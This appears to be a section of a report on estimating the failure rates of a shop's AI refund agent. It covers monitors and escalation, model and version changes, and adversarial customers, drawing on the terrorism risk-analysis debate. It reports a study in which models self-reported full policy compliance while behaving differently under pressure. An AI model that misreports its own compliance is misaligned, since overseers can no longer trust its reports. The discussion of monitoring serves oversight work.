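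This scheme treats more uncertainty as irreducible than this report's working definition does. One of its examples of structural change is a system that switches between a model for adults and a model for children. The system's designers may not know which model will handle a given scan, but a monitor can read that from the log, so for the monitor the uncertainty is epistemic and easy to remove. Zhang, Yue and He call such changes only "operationally" irreducible.

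Ontological uncertainty also differs from completeness uncertainty, which is epistemic. The closest equivalents of completeness uncertainty in the heart-scan framework are on its epistemological side. For example, a hospital might buy an ultrasound machine that gives higher readings on average than the machines used to collect the training data. The agent that sorts incoming cases could then report healthy patients as abnormal.

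The framework records each uncertainty as it is detected, described and reduced. The uncertainty may then be resolved, escalated to a person, or "expired", meaning that somebody made the decision anyway and recorded the remaining doubt. A person who receives an escalated case sees the conflicting evidence, the system's assumptions and the possible consequences, which would also help a refund reviewer. But the process starts with detection, so a failure that no check picks up never enters the record. The framework partly allows for this by treating frequent staff overrides as a sign of a hidden problem.

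Zhang, Yue and He write in their abstract that the case study showed improved reliability and easier fault diagnosis. However, the paper contains illustrative examples but no measurements, and they leave implementation to future work. It is therefore still unknown whether their design for managing uncertainty prevents wrong diagnoses.

### When the pipeline or its customers change

An operator who knows every failure mode can still have the wrong failure rate, because the record describes an earlier version of the pipeline.

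In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) moved agents between three open-weight models while keeping the same persona, memory and rules. In 5,760 compliance tests across 12 regulated fields, only some changes of model significantly altered the agents' behaviour. Every model's self-report indicated full compliance with the policy, but the models' decisions under pressure differed. The shop would therefore learn very little from asking a new model whether it follows the refund policy.

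Upgrades within one model family can also cause new failures. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers five such upgrades and six benchmarks, and finds that average accuracy can rise even when the new version fails on cases the old one got right. If an upgrade fixed 7 refunds in every 100 and broke 5 others, accuracy would rise by 2 points, but the monitor's rules for identifying risky refunds could be out of date. No single signal predicted the new failures across all tasks. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked best on harder mathematics and code.

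The prompt also affects the size of the change. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), language models judged whether search results were relevant. Upgrading from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 produced a regression rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with a rubric-based prompt. These models were not acting as agents, so the figures are only a rough guide to agent pipelines.

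Sometimes the software around a model changes while the model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that coding-agent releases with large changes to the layer connecting the agent to its model tended to be less effective, with a correlation of −0.336. One such change altered how the program translated the model's tool calls, and tests of the tools themselves could not detect it.

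Providers may also change their systems without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day. The paper suggests an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure as the cause, although ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

To see what this does to an estimate, suppose that staff have checked 1,000 runs of the old refund pipeline and found 100 wrong refunds. The provider then replaces the model, and 10 of the first 50 runs that staff check are wrong. The shop can treat its old record in three ways:

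| Old record | Failures and runs counted | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at full weight | 110 in 1,050 | 10.5% |
| Discounted to a tenth | 20 in 150 | 13.3% |
| Discarded | 10 in 50 | 20.0% |

If a review costs $12 and a wrong refund costs $100, reviewing every refund is worthwhile once the failure rate exceeds 12%. A shop that gave its old record full weight would skip the reviews, while a shop that discounted or discarded that record would start them.

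The weight of a tenth can be based on how much earlier updates changed the failure rate. Suppose they moved it up or down with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Even unlimited data on the old version would then leave the new version's rate uncertain by 3 points. At a failure rate of 10%, 100 checked runs of the new version would leave the same uncertainty, since √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03. The old runs can therefore never reduce the uncertainty more than about 100 new runs would, and checking another 1,000 old ones would add almost nothing.

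Discarding the record makes more sense when the change is large or the new results differ sharply from the old. If the failure rate were still 10%, the chance of ten or more failures in 50 runs would be about 2.5%. Discarding the record also makes the estimate less precise, since the 20% estimated from the 50 new runs alone has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict version of this for monitors that compare an agent's behaviour with a baseline. When the provider releases a new model version, the operator suspends the agent, deletes the baseline and the stored runs, and reinstates the agent only after it passes validation again. The rule is meant to prevent the false alarms or, worse, false confidence that an old baseline can cause. Kang and Hsu's results suggest that it would sometimes discard usable data, but an operator can't tell which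 changes are harmless without testing them.

When changes are gradual, the shop can give older results less weight. Suppose staff check 100 runs a day and give each day's results 90% of the weight of the next day's. If the failure rate is 10%, the standard error of the estimated rate never falls below about 0.7 percentage points, however many years of records the shop keeps.

A change in customers is easier to handle if the records include the right variable. Suppose a sale raises the share of orders with several similar items from 50% to 80%. If the pipeline still gets 18% of refunds on those orders wrong and 2% of the others, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 14.8%. The shop can calculate this increase from old runs alone.

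*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), written for industrial control systems, recommends logging the model's identifier with every decision, replaying recorded faults at each update, and documenting a fallback. A refund monitor could also log the versions of the prompts, tools and policy index. When any of them changes, the monitor could lower the payment caps and send more cases to staff until it has enough new results. Replaying a fixed set of cases every day would help reveal changes that the provider did not announce. If the provider still offers the old model, the shop can also go back to it.

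Nuclear operators sometimes have to approve a change without a model that predicts its effect. Drouin and colleagues describe assuming that the change makes equipment less reliable by some factor, showing that the effect on risk would be small, and then monitoring the equipment to confirm that the factor is not exceeded. They add that the available data must be able to test whether it is exceeded. If the shop assumes that an update could at most double its 10% failure rate, it needs about 70 checked runs to have a roughly 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the 5% significance level.

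### People who respond to the defence

Unlike a software update, a dishonest customer may choose a request because of how the monitor works. Suppose the shop pays one type of claim without review because only 1% of such claims were dishonest last year. If dishonest customers learn which type it is, that share may rise. The shop could not predict the rise from last year's claims, however many it had recorded.

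Risk analysts argued about this problem after the US Department of Homeland Security applied PRA to terrorism. A common formula was

Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

where P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) is the probability that it succeeds, and C is the loss if it does.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defends the use of probabilities. It treats P(A), the probability of an attack, as an analyst's degree of belief given current defences, to be reassessed whenever the defences change. Ezell and colleagues see this as no different in principle from conditioning a probability on the state of a machine. They also argue that numbers prevent misunderstandings. In 1951, US intelligence officials called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", and the odds they had in mind later turned out to range from 20% to 80%. Ezell and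 colleagues concede that a defender can rarely tell whether an adversary has noticed a new defence, so they suggest showing decision makers the old and new estimates side by side.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that acting on an estimate can make it wrong. Attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a forecast. If they learn which attacks the defender ranks as most likely and avoid them, the ranking becomes wrong.

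They also show that past frequencies can mislead even when the defender keeps the analysis secret. Their invented data cover two types of attack:

| Attackers | Type A: successes | Type B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B succeeds about twice as often as type A within both groups of attackers, but type A has the higher overall success rate, 46% against 11%, only because nearly all the skilled attackers chose it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A defender who saw only the totals would protect against type A, and if that drove attackers to type B, the success rate within each group would roughly double. Collecting more totals would only make these misleading rates more precise.

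The best way to allocate protection also depends on what attackers can learn in future. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, one attack has a 60% chance of success and the other 30%. If attackers can find out beforehand whether the first would work, they will switch to the second 40% of the time. Dividing the protection between the two then saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for protecting against the first alone, which would seem the obvious choice from the chances of success.

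Ezell responded that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox pointed out in their reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) considered threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break risk into parts. Even if it is, multiplying estimates of the three may not show where to spend money.

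Both sides accept that a new defence calls for new estimates. Ezell and colleagues' approach is reasonable for forecasting next month's dishonest claims if the shop keeps the same checks and claimants learn nothing new. Brown and Cox have the stronger case when the shop is choosing a new check, because its records do not show how people would behave under a check it has never used. Unlike counter-terrorism analysts, the shop receives claims every day, so it can try a new check on a random sample and measure the result, though that result will also become outdated as people adapt.

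Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised the formula before this exchange. His alternative, which SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes, is for the defender to predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then choose the defence with that response in mind. Suppose a false claim gains a customer $120 if it succeeds and costs the customer $480 if the shop discovers it. With a random share r of claims under review, and reviews that always find the truth, a false claim breaks even when

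(1 − r) × $120 = r × $480

This gives r = 20%, so reviewing more than 20% of claims makes false claims unprofitable on average. But the shop is guessing what discovery costs the customer. If that cost might be as low as $240, the shop would need to review more than a third of claims. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of caution, in which the defender chooses the action that limits the worst expected loss over all the possibilities it cannot exclude.

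If an accidental failure reached the $2,000 daily cap on one day in a hundred, it would cost an average of $20 a day, but someone who had found a weakness could reach the cap every day until the shop noticed. The shop should therefore set the cap at an amount it could afford to lose repeatedly, even if its records suggest that such losses are rare. Novelty detection protects less against deliberate misuse than against accidents, because a person who adapts to the monitor may send requests that look ordinary.

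Passing doubtful claims to staff works only while staff have time to read them. If they can review 20 claims a day and the monitor flags 60 after an update or a wave of false claims, the other 40 should wait for review. This delays payment to honest customers, but the shop cannot recall a bank transfer.
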